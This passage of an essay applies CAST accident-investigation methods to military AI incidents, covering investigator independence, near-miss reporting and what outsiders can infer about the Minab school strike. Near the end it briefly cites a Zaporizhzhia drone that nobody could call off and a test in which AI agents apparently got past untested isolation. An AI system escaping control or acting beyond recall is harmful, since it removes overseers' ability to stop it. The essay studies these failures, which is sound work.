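Investigators who belong to the chain of command understand the equipment and can get access quickly, but they may have to criticise the people who decide their promotions. According to joelparkerhenderson's summary of CAST guidance, the team should be independent of the managers involved and report to a higher level. In a targeting case, the decisions may go as high as the minister, so the team needs someone from outside the ministry, as Haddon-Cave was in the Nimrod Review.

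Outside review can change an investigation's findings. According to the official Black Hawk report, the fighters' second electronic check got no reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code. Leveson and colleagues note that GAO later cited an Air Force analysis that found the fighters should have received a reply whatever the code. An armed force that had accepted the first explanation might have corrected the codes and left a fault in the equipment.

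Armed forces could learn many more lessons from near misses than from accidents, but they share few reports of them. American civil pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional ones. The brigade could use a similar scheme when someone stops a wrong strike at the last moment. These reports would also show which safeguard worked. A unit that files many reports looks worse than one that hides its near misses, so the ministry should never rank units by the number they file.

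### What an outsider can conclude about 2025 and 2026

An outside analyst can complete only part of a CAST investigation of the Minab school strike from public information. The analyst can define the loss, draw a rough control structure, and conclude that information about the school did not reach the people who approved the target. The third step is not possible because the public does not know what Maven displayed about the site or what the approving officer believed, so an outsider cannot say how much the software contributed.

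The wreckage of the Zaporizhzhia drone supports the conclusion that nobody could call it off, but it does not firmly establish which decisions its software made. The Hugging Face attack is better documented because the agents' messages survived and outside investigators could read them. That evidence is a good reason to distrust isolation that has not been tested, though it comes from a company's test rather than a military operation.

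None of these cases supports an estimate of how often military AI causes accidents. Such an estimate would require the number of nominations the systems made, the number people approved and the number that proved wrong. No government has published all three for the systems in these cases.
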